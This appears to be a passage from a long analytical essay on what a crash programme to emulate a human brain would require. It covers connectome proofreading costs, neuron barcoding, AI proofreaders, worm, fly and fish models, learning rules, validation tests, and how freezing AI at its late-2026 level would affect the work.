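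At the same pace, proofreading a human brain would take 4.6 million person-years if labour grows with the number of neurons, or 8.9 million if it grows with volume. Volume is arguably the better measure, because proofreaders follow fibres through tissue and the cerebellum has many cells but little volume. At $50,000 a person-year, the work would cost $230–450 billion. To bring that down to $10 billion, software would have to cut the remaining labour by another factor of 23 to 45.

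Other recent tools have saved much less:

- *Autoproof* (2025) describes software trained on past corrections to the male fly map. It could deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading workflow at a fifth of the cost. In a separate test it attached 200,000 loose fragments, which would have taken people four years of work, but this raised the share of connections captured by only 1.3 percentage points.
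- *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33 percent cut in manual time for tracing chosen neurons.
- *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents a tool that corrects neurons from their three-dimensional shapes, but concludes that large maps free of errors still need proofreading after segmentation.

Multiplying these savings together would overstate the total, because the tools fix some of the same errors. Easy errors also get fixed first, so the remaining errors will probably take longer than average to correct.

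### Giving each neuron a barcode

To test PRISM, E11 Bio's barcoding method, Park and colleagues built 18 slightly different versions of a protein that spreads through the whole cell. They put the genes for these proteins into viruses and injected a mixture of the viruses into the hippocampus of a living mouse. Each neuron took up a random selection, so the presence or absence of each protein worked like one digit of an 18-digit binary number. After the mouse's death, the team swelled slices of the brain fivefold, then stained and imaged them in 12 rounds to read out the 18 barcode proteins and five synapse markers.

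The imaged volume was about 0.01 cubic millimetres and contained 298 cell bodies. Of these, 146 (49 percent) had at least one barcode protein, and 80 percent of the labelled cells had a combination that no other cell in the volume shared. Park and colleagues report that, with the barcodes, the segmentation software could trace about eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single-colour image of the same labelled cells.

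Despite the eightfold gain in distance, barcodes reduced the edits needed by only about half, from 1,466 to 690, in the part of the test that counted corrections. When software then rejoined fragments with matching barcodes, the contribution of splits to the standard measure of segmentation error fell from 0.144 to 0.057, but the contribution of mergers rose from 0.010 to 0.029. The baseline was also fairly weak, since it was neither an electron microscope image nor a general protein stain, so the result does not show how much barcodes would add to PATHFINDER.

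An eightfold gain in distance helps most when the software is already nearly good enough. If the chance of an error falls from 1 percent per millimetre to an eighth of that, the chance of tracing a 150-millimetre axon rises from 22 to 83 percent. If the error rate starts at 50 percent per millimetre, the same reduction leaves the chance of tracing the axon close to zero. Barcodes can also bridge damaged tissue, and Park and colleagues reconnected fibres across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. For a human brain cut into more than a million blocks, bridging gaps may be more useful than the gain in distance.

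Eighteen proteins allow at most about 262,000 combinations, and the effective number is lower because viruses deliver the proteins unevenly. In simulations based on the measured deliveries, only half the cells had a unique barcode once about 5,000 cells were labelled. Payne expects to reach millions or billions of combinations. Barcodes do not have to be unique across a whole brain, since software can also use position to tell neurons apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 ideal digits, about 10 million human neurons, a small fraction of the total, would share a barcode with a cell they connect to.

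Reading the barcodes might not add much imaging. Park and colleagues used voxels of 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, each about 98 times the volume of a 10-nanometre cube. Twelve rounds at that resolution would add only about 12 percent to the voxels of one structural scan at 10 nanometres, though the tissue would still have to go through twelve rounds of staining. But neighbouring fibres might blur together at that resolution if a program labelled every neuron instead of half of them.

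The greater difficulty with a human brain is getting the barcodes into the cells. Only living cells can make the proteins, and the proteins need time to spread to the ends of the axons, so a donor would have to receive the genes well before death. Intravenous viruses reach only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who think that reaching nearly all of them will take further breakthroughs in delivery. Someone planning an assisted death might consent to the treatment, but regulators would have to approve a brain-wide dose of experimental viruses with no medical benefit. The viruses, or the immune reaction to them, could also damage the brain to be copied. The method would not work on brains preserved before the treatment existed.

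A crash program should therefore not count on barcodes in its human donor. They could still be very useful in the mouse rehearsals, because researchers can inject any region of a mouse's brain and might eventually breed mice that make the barcodes in every cell. Software could then be trained on barcoded mouse tissue, where the correct tracing is partly known, and used on unlabelled human tissue. Nobody has yet shown that software trained this way would trace human neurons well enough.

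### AI models as proofreaders

A correction is usually a small visual judgement, such as whether two coloured fragments belong to the same cell, so general AI models are obvious candidates to make it. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on pictures of neuron shapes from the fly brain and from MICrONS. The models answered 75 to 85 percent of the questions about splits correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were poor at recognising mergers and did worse than human experts.

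Li and colleagues gave newer models the electron microscope images themselves and asked yes-or-no questions about places where proofreaders had either corrected the segmentation or left it alone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 57 and 73 percent without examples, and between 62 and 76 percent after seeing four. Smaller open models scored close to chance before training. After training on about 530,000 past decisions, they reached roughly 94 to 95 percent on splits and 90 to 91 percent on mergers, matching a network built for the task.

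Those decisions came from *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), which contains 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on neurons from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. Brown and colleagues trained a single vision network on both the microscope images and the neurons' shapes, and it matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying mergers. Its confidence was also a good guide to whether it was right, as long as the tissue resembled its training data. A crash program could therefore accept the network's high-confidence decisions and send only the doubtful ones to people.

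Software that matched human accuracy on single decisions would still leave work for people. If a neuron needs 700 corrections and software gets 95 percent of them right, 35 errors remain, plus any the software introduces by changing things that were correct. If the whole $10 billion budget were spent on the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, each would get about 85 seconds of human time. At 40 hours for 700 edits, one edit takes about three and a half minutes, so people could make fewer than one correction for every two neurons. If each neuron needed 700 corrections, software would have to make more than 99.9 percent of them without human help.

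The tests are also easier than real proofreading because each question points to the place in dispute, while a proofreader has to find the errors first. But the general models in these tests saw only still pictures and had to answer in one word, whereas a proofreader can rotate the neuron, follow it in both directions and compare it with others. An AI agent with the same tools might do considerably better, although checking billions of neurons this way would add a computing cost that nobody has estimated.

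Human tissue needs the most additional data. When Li and colleagues tested models on human images after training them only on mouse and fly images, the best scores fell to about 85 percent on splits and 77 percent on mergers. Their main test set contained more than 5,000 human decisions about splits, but only 60 about mergers. A crash program could fix this early by having a thousand proofreaders work on surgical samples for a year. At four minutes a decision, they would produce about 30 million labelled human decisions for $50 million.

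### How accurate the map must be

No published study appears to have measured how many wiring errors an emulation can tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the broader question of how much biological detail is needed as unresolved, and they do not set an error rate for tracing. "Human-level" accuracy is therefore only a comparison with proofreaders and does not show whether the resulting brain would work.

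An emulation could probably tolerate some types of error better than others. Living brains can lose a fair number of cells and connections and still function, which is some reason to think an emulation could tolerate scattered splits. There is no comparable evidence for mergers, because injury doesn't connect a neuron to thousands of another cell's partners. Errors in detecting single synapses are probably less serious, since each affects only one connection and they don't accumulate along an axon. In the PRISM test, software scored 0.85 at assigning synapses to neurons, where 1 means perfect agreement with human annotators.

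The missing accuracy threshold could change the labour cost considerably. To trace 90 percent of 150-millimetre axons without an error, software and proofreaders together could make no more than one mistake every 1.4 metres, and to trace 99 percent, no more than one every 15 metres. A program might pay for years of unnecessary checking if it set its target too high, or discover only when it ran the model that the target was too low.

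Researchers could start measuring this now in the fruit fly, using existing maps and models. They would add splits and mergers to a finished map at increasing rates, rerun the model each time, and record the rate at which its activity or behaviour went wrong. The work would need computers and a small team, but no new tissue or microscopes. The results would not transfer directly to humans, and present fly models reproduce too little behaviour for a thorough test. The experiment would still show whether mergers do much more harm than splits, which would help engineers choose settings for the segmentation software before they trace a mouse brain.

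## Turning a wiring map into a working model

To run a finished map as a model, researchers must also know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. They can measure these properties in a few cells at a time, but no instrument can measure them throughout a mammal's brain. A crash program would have to predict them from the anatomy and molecules in the scan, and nobody has yet done that well enough to emulate even a worm.

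### What a map leaves out

The simplest useful model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V drifts back towards a resting level while input from other neurons pushes it up or down:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I(t)

Here I(t) is the input and τ sets how quickly the effect of earlier input fades. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. If neuron j connects to neuron i through n_ij synapses, each spike in j changes the input to i by

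w_ij = g × s_j × n_ij

where s_j is +1 if neuron j excites its partners and −1 if it inhibits them, and g converts a number of synapses into a change of voltage.

The map supplies only n_ij of these quantities. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how modellers fill in the rest. Software predicts s_j from the neurotransmitter each neuron seems to release, and its mistakes carry over into the model. Modellers usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, though the relation probably isn't linear. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) notes that the map also lacks the delay at each synapse and the concentrations of dozens of ion channels, the membrane pores that control a neuron's voltage.

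Neurons also influence one another without synapses. The worm *C. elegans* makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and alter other neurons for seconds or hours. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi's team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptide signalling.

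With expansion microscopy, technicians could also stain receptors and ion channels. A structure-to-function model would use this information to help predict the values in each neuron's equations. Schons expects even a fairly simple model neuron to need 100 to 10,000 values. At 1,000 per neuron, a human brain would need 86 trillion, so the values have to come from a general rule.

It isn't clear how many molecules the rule would need as inputs. Schons warns that hundreds might matter. With about five stains to a round, 200 proteins would take 40 rounds of imaging, which at full resolution would make the scan 40 times as long. Researchers could therefore save a great deal of money by finding out which molecules can be left out, and they can do this in small animals.

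### Why nobody can record every neuron

If researchers could record every neuron while stimulating the brain in many ways, they could work out most of the missing values by fitting the model to the recordings. They can't record every neuron in a mammal, because living tissue scatters light. Asterisk puts the depth limit of current methods at about 0.75 millimetres, and even the most specialised microscopes can't distinguish single neurons deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Most of a human brain lies deeper than that. Electrodes reach further, but each one damages the tissue it passes through, and an implanted array usually records no more than about 1,000 neurons.

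The largest optical recordings cover about a million neurons of mouse cortex, or 1.4 percent of the neurons in the mouse's brain, roughly 20 times a second. That is about 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that complete recordings would need 200 readings a second from every neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Present methods fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. More microscopes would not help, because the light still would not reach the deeper cells.

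Small animals are easier, but not as easy as their size suggests. Microscopes can record the activity of about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and about half of those in a worm. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Many different sets of parameter values can also reproduce the same recording of undisturbed activity. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

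The remaining option is the plan outlined earlier, which is to learn the structure-to-function rule in small animals and then apply it to mammals. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out what data it requires.

A crash program should also collect training data from mammals. Researchers can learn a rule from a good sample of neurons, without recording the whole brain. They could record activity in many patches of mouse brain and then map the wiring of the same patches, as MICrONS did with a cubic millimetre of cortex. Recording from deep regions would require electrodes or surgery to expose them, so researchers would sample fewer neurons there.

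### The worm

Researchers have been trying to model the worm since at least 1991. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated its motor circuits, and the simulation reacted to a virtual poke on the head. But according to Asterisk, the group had used machine learning to find parameter values that would produce that reaction. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulated body that could crawl, but the neurons driving its muscles received no sensory feedback. Also in 2011, David Dalrymple, who was starting a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up in 2012, and no one has solved it since.

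The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, dividing each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses food and wriggles towards it in a realistic zigzag. However, its builders could check only five neurons against electrical recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings of real worms. The synapses also stay fixed, so the virtual worm cannot learn, whereas real worms learn to associate smells with food or harm.

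### Fly models

A much cruder model has worked better for the fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every neuron had the same threshold and time constant, and the strength of each connection followed the formula above. The team fitted only one value, g, which Mineault says they found by trial and error. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which other neurons fired, including those that extend the fly's mouthparts. They also silenced neurons one after another to see which ones the response depended on. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with living flies, 91 percent were correct.

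This is a striking result for a model with one fitted number, and it is good evidence that wiring largely determines some reflexes. But the tests covered feeding and grooming, and most of the virtual brain stayed silent. The model does not include hunger and cannot learn. Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives their function, whereas in mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning.

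*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, by Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), comes closer to what a human program would need. The team built a network from the connections among 64 cell types in the fly's motion-sensing pathways. They treated the properties of the neurons and synapses as unknowns and used deep learning to find values that let the network detect visual motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of real neurons across 26 studies, even though the team never fitted it to recordings of neurons.

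The method works because biologists know what the circuit is for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Researchers could write a training task for the human retina, and perhaps for early visual cortex, but they would not know what to write for most of the frontal lobes.

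### Eon's fly and its critics

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly as an integration of published parts. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds simulated sensory input into the brain model and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. It then moves the body accordingly.

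A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon Systems used only a handful. Some controlled steering and another set the speed, but separate controllers trained to imitate walking flies moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. Eon also calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly models at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Brunton and colleagues illustrated the problem in *The digital sphinx*, posted two weeks after Eon's announcement. They connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked,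 but all the learning had taken place in the artificial network, so the walking wasn't evidence that the brain was right for the body.

One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* wanted Brunton's team to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network, to test whether the wiring contributed anything. Another noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might in fact supply a rhythm useful for walking. Neither objection supports the claim that the fly was an upload. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

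Hobbyists produced many similar demonstrations in September 2026, when the male fly map came out. One showed a fly playing the video game Beat Saber, but its author said he had overtrained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault says that running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem. The male map should help because it includes the nerve cord, where the brain's commands become signals to the muscles. A human program would face the same difficulty with the spinal cord, hearing and speech.

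### A fish with both recordings and a map

The larval zebrafish will soon provide the most direct test of how much wiring reveals about activity. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a public benchmark built on recordings that the Harvard, Janelia and Google team made before imaging its fish. The recordings last two hours, with about one reading a second from each neuron. The fish, its head held still, watched moving patterns and flashes of light in nine tasks. Modellers train programs on part of the recording from eight tasks, then try to predict the rest, as well as activity in the ninth task, which is left out of training.

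Prediction is still difficult, especially more than one step ahead. One team trained a network on raw video of the whole brain, and it did better than earlier methods when it was given a short stretch of past activity, but not a longer one. Training it on two other fish first did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single failure, but a generic emulation depends on combining data from many brains, so further failures would be worrying.

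Once the same fish's connectome has been proofread, researchers can train one model on past activity alone and another on past activity plus the wiring. The difference in their accuracy would measure how much the wiring improves prediction. The recordings are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons, so the comparison will cover slow changes in activity but miss individual spikes.

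An earlier result from a small part of the fish's brain is encouraging. Vishwanathan's team mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem and built a very simple model from the number of synapses between them. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Those circuits do a simple job, but the result shows that wiring from one animal can predict activity in others.

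### Missing data or missing understanding

Asterisk argues that attempts to model the worm have fallen short because modellers lacked data. People who doubt that emulation is possible often cite these attempts. The worm's wiring has been known for 40 years, but the map contains no electrical properties, and for decades researchers could measure those only by placing electrodes on about three neurons at a time. The first really good fluorescent sensors of neural activity arrived between 2013 and 2015, after most of the early projects had stalled. The worm is also hard to film. Schons notes that its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and that recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of their neurons.

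A modelling study by Simeon's team gives a rough idea of how much data is missing. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 steps of activity, each 0.7 seconds long. With their best-scaling design, doubling the data divided the error by 1.57, so the error shrank roughly as

error ∝ (number of worms)^−0.65

Thirty times as much data would cut the error by a factor of about nine. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would extend the predictions from 20 steps to 180, or about two minutes, and would require some 8,400 worms. If each worm were recorded for 16 minutes, as in one large dataset, that would take 2,240 hours, little more than a working year for one person at a single microscope. The extrapolation may fail, and a program that predicts activity is still not an emulation. But this is so little recording that the lack of data is due more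 to how little effort has gone into the worm than to the difficulty of the problem.

Others argue that researchers do not know what to measure. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* writes that it is generally unclear which biological quantities matter and at what level of detail. The reviewer cites the failure of Blue Brain, a very large attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail, as a warning against assuming that more detail will produce a working model. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, tells the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what would be "good enough".

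The same reviewer cites Eve Marder, who found that neural circuits in different animals can produce nearly the same rhythm with quite different combinations of ion channels and synapse strengths. This is a problem for a generic emulation, because a circuit built from the average of two animals' values may not produce the rhythm at all. A team that pooled measurements from thousands of brains could end up with a set of values that would not work in any of them.

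For the worm, the case for missing data seems stronger, because nobody has yet collected enough recordings to test fairly whether the problem is missing understanding. If the problem is data, models should keep improving as recordings accumulate, even at predicting what happens when researchers switch off neurons that were never switched off in the training data. The models should still fail on those new experiments if the problem is understanding, even as they get better at matching familiar recordings. A 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs would take thousands of hours of experiments, so a crash program could run this test almost immediately.

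Even a clear answer would not transfer directly to mammals. Few of the worm's neurons fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses. This may be part of why a simple spiking model has worked better in the fly, which has nearly 500 times as many neurons.

### Update rules

None of these models changes with experience the way an animal does. Update rules are the largest unknown in the program because they operate on so many timescales. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for a second after a burst of spikes. Longer-lasting changes develop over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry and are less well understood.

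The best-known rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving neuron, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires a time Δt after, the synapse gets weaker:

change in strength = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first

change in strength = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the sender fires second

This rule has only four constants and fits many laboratory experiments, but in a living brain the constants vary with cell type, synapse position, recent activity, and chemicals such as dopamine. Nobody knows how well rules measured under laboratory stimulation describe a brain during normal activity.

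Learning is easy to disrupt. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, can stop people from forming memories while they can still hold a conversation, and lack of sleep also impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would therefore probably behave sensibly at first and get worse over time. For example, an error that weakened a synapse by 1 percent a day would remove 97 percent of its strength in a year.

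The rules are difficult to measure because the methods that show a synapse's molecules destroy it, so researchers can see a synapse before or after it changes, but not both. The most direct way around this is to grow very large numbers of neurons in dishes. Technicians would turn stem cells into neurons of a known type, which takes one to three months, then stimulate them in a chosen pattern and chemical setting. After a set time, they would fix the cells and measure their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement would cost perhaps $30 to $100 in supplies and microscope time, and one microscope could make about 17,000 measurements a year.

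| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated culture systems | Cost of a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Suppose there are 3,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with 10 patterns of stimulation in 10 chemical settings, wait for 5 different lengths of time, and repeat everything 10 times. That makes 15 million measurements and costs about $1 billion. If the chemicals interact, so that researchers need 100 settings instead of 10, the number rises to 150 million and the cost to around $10 billion. If many types of neuron share the same chemistry, a million measurements might be enough. A crash program could afford any of these,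 but not the last row of the table, which would cost more than the rest of the program.

More money also won't make neurons mature faster. If each round of experiments takes four months and researchers need ten rounds to find the right questions, the work will take more than three years, however many dishes they run at once. Neurons grown in a dish may behave differently from those in an adult brain, so the program would still have to check the rules in living animals.

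Cheap connectomes would make one such check possible. Schons expects additional fly maps to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once software does nearly all the proofreading. At $250,000 per map, a team could train 100 flies, leave another 100 untrained, and map all 200 brains for $50 million. Comparing the two groups would show where learning had changed the wiring, even though each brain could be examined only once. Natural variation might hide small changes, since as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

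Simulating the chemistry is the main alternative, but it is currently much too expensive. Simulating ten seconds of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine has taken about 2,400 processor-core-hours. Simulating a more complete set of reactions for minutes or hours might cost $20,000 to $2 million per synapse, even on AI chips. A simulation shows every step of the change instead of only the end, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer of them, but that would not make up the difference in price.

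### The ladder of animals

A program would test its methods on progressively larger brains. The proportion of neurons that researchers can record falls at each stage, so the model must rely increasingly on structure.

| Animal | Neurons | Share anyone can record at once | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, fly or larval fish | 300 to 140,000 | up to about 80% | low hundreds of millions of dollars for all three |
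| Mouse | 70 million | about 1% | about $1 billion |
| Marmoset | roughly 600 million | well under 1% | no published estimate |
| Human | 86 billion | almost none | the remainder of the program |

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, and that building a production line for the data would cost around $100 million. A crash program would work on the worm, fly and fish at the same time and repeat the experiments in many individuals, which would bring the total to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Three years looks optimistic for an emulation that learns, because present models do so little.

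If that succeeds, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but says it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. The mouse is the most informative test before a human because it would be the first emulation of a brain that nobody can record in full. Researchers would predict neural activity in regions left out of the training data, then check the predictions against new recordings from those regions in living mice. They would also test whether the emulated mouse could learn a maze at a normal speed and remember it a month later.

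Experiments on a primate would test whether rules learned in mice hold in a brain more like ours. The marmoset, a small monkey, has a brain of about 8 cubic centimetres, about 16 times the volume of a mouse's. With the best light-sheet microscope now available, imaging it would take about 560 microscope-years and cost less than $60 million in equipment and upkeep. The delay would matter more than the money, since the program would have to trace, model and test another brain. If time were very short, researchers might instead use living samples of human cortex removed during surgery. They could record from the neurons in a sample, map them, and check the predictions of the mouse-trained model. These samples would reveal little about deeper parts of the brain or about how distant regions work together.

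Much of this work can overlap. Teams can measure update rules throughout, and can build and test microscopes for the mouse while others are still modelling flies. Factories can start making microscopes for the human scan before the mouse emulation works, as long as the optics are unlikely to change. Validation is harder to overlap, because nobody can test a structure-to-function model of the mouse until it exists.

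Skipping the small animals would be the biggest risk. If a mouse emulation then failed, researchers could not tell which of many possible causes was to blame, because they could record so little of a mouse's brain. Skipping the mouse would mean trusting a rule that had worked only in animals where researchers could check nearly every neuron. Skipping the primate would be a smaller risk, provided that the human surgical samples give good results.

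The program could also start the human scan before the mouse emulation had passed its tests. If waiting would take five years, and the team had an even chance of having chosen the right stains, starting early would save two and a half years on average. If the stains proved wrong, the team would have to scan another brain, but it would already have the microscopes and might finish no later than if it had waited. The wasted scan would cost roughly $10–20 billion at the speed of the best current light-sheet microscope. With crash funding, this is a reasonable bet for a generic emulation, but for an individual emulation it would risk the only copy of someone's brain.

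### Knowing whether a human emulation works

There is no agreed test of a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's main problems and want tests to cover how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds to deliberate disturbances. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for defined success criteria after the Eon video. A simulation's size doesn't show how faithfully it copies a brain. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, mentioned earlier, took its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show cells, and averaged only 600 synapses per neuron.

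Convincing behaviour is weak evidence too. Liu's team built a robotic fish that holds its position in a current by sight alone, but each unit in its network stands for a whole population of neurons, and the network isn't a copy of any fish's brain. A better test is to look for internal activity that nobody trained the model to produce. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for the activity of the fly's compass, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves around as the fly turns. A real copy should have the bump and keep it in the right place when the fly turns in the dark.

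For small animals and mice, researchers can use the animals' own variety as a standard:

score = (difference between emulation and animal) ÷ (difference between two animals)

A score near 1 would mean that the emulation resembled a real fly about as closely as another fly does. The team should measure this score on new tasks, with neurons switched off, after doses of drugs, and over longer and longer periods. It should also repeat every test with the wiring shuffled. If the shuffled version scores equally well, the connectome isn't making the emulation any more accurate.

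A human emulation would be harder to judge, because nobody could compare it with a full recording of a human brain. Doctors could check whether it slept and woke, showed normal brain waves, and stopped showing consciousness-like activity under a simulated anaesthetic. Psychologists could test whether it saw visual illusions, had the usual limits on short-term memory, and forgot things in the usual pattern. A generic emulation that had to learn from the beginning would be especially hard to assess, because either a fault in the model or a lack of upbringing could explain why it couldn't speak after a month.

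Emulating a specific person would allow a much sharper test. Before death, the donor could answer several hundred questions about private memories, with the answers kept secret from the people building the model. On 100 questions with four choices each, guessing would score about 25. A score of 50 would be nearly six standard deviations above chance, and the donor's consistency when taking the test twice would show what score to expect from a perfect copy. The builders would have to avoid training any part of the system on the donor's letters or recordings, because a language model trained on them could answer correctly without using memories from the emulated brain. They should also scramble the synapse strengths in a second copy and confirm that the memories disappear.

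Passing that test would show that the memories had survived, but not that the update rules were right. To check the rules, researchers would have to see whether the emulation could learn new things for months of its own time and keep its character. If it ran a hundred times slower than a living brain, as the largest simulations have, one week of its life would take nearly two years.

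## What holding AI at its late-2026 level changes

Several of the costs above depend on software that doesn't exist yet, such as a network that can trace neurons in expanded human tissue. A pause on AI might not allow anyone to train that network.

### Three ways to freeze AI

The loosest rule would forbid new general-purpose models but let anyone train specialised networks, for example to trace neurons or sharpen microscope images. A stricter rule would forbid any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. The strictest would forbid training altogether, so the program could use only unmodified models that existed in December 2026.

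| Rule | Tracing | Structure-to-function model | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new general models | keeps improving | keeps improving | general research help stays at the 2026 level |
| No large training runs | nearly unaffected | a whole-mouse model may exceed the limit | same |
| Existing models only | stuck with the networks of 2026 | mostly blocked | compression software can't adapt to new microscopes |

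A size limit would hardly affect tracing, because proofreading networks are small. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text or image. Suppose the program trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 million proofreading decisions, each 2,000 tokens long:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁶) × 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

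One H100 chip could do this in under four months, for about $5,000 in rent.

Fitting a model of a mouse brain is a much bigger job. Schons estimates that simulating one with the simplest model neurons takes up to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Fitting it to recordings takes perhaps three times as much work as running it, because the software must also calculate how each parameter affected the error. If researchers had 100 hours of recordings and went over them 100 times, they would need

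3 × 10¹⁶ × 3,600 × 100 × 100 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

A treaty that capped training at 10²³ operations would therefore allow the proofreading network but forbid the mouse model, even though renting chips for the mouse model would cost only about a million dollars. Researchers could stay under the cap by fitting one brain region at a time, but they would have to guess the signals each region receives from the others.

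A ban on all training would nearly end the program. Lappalainen's team found the properties of their fly neurons by training a network, and building a larger emulation would probably require the same. Only very simple models, like Shiu's with its single fitted value, could clearly still be built. Tracing would also be less accurate, because nobody could retrain the AI proofreaders for human tissue. Proofreaders trained only on mouse and fly images made about two and a half times as many mistakes on human tissue as on the kinds of images they had trained on.

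The loosest rule makes the most sense for a pause meant to last until emulation arrives, since a network that outlines cells has few other uses. But this rule would be harder to enforce. Segmenting a human brain in one year would take about 130,000 H100s. The same chips could perform about 10²⁷ operations in that year, enough to train a very large general model, so inspectors would have to check what the program's computers were doing.

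### What late-2026 systems add to research

The program could still use the general models of late 2026 as research assistants. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

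METR's estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months, held up better in that reanalysis. At this rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a freeze would give up a great deal of progress within its first year or two if the trend would otherwise have continued.

Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. But these tasks are only about a ninth as long as those the best models complete half the time on METR's benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap when agents must succeed 80 percent of the time. The task length extrapolated from METR's benchmark is then 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's.

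AI agents' success also varies a lot with the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for the systems that run finished models. An emulation program would involve plenty of monitoring, such as watching thousands of microscopes for faults, as well as plenty of work similar to those coding jobs, such as writing fast software to simulate billions of neurons.

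The OpenAI figures allow a rough estimate of how much time agents would save. Suppose a researcher hands a three-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task personally in the 54 percent of cases where the agent fails. The average time falls to

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

which is about 1.4 times as fast. Without the checking it would be 1.85 times.

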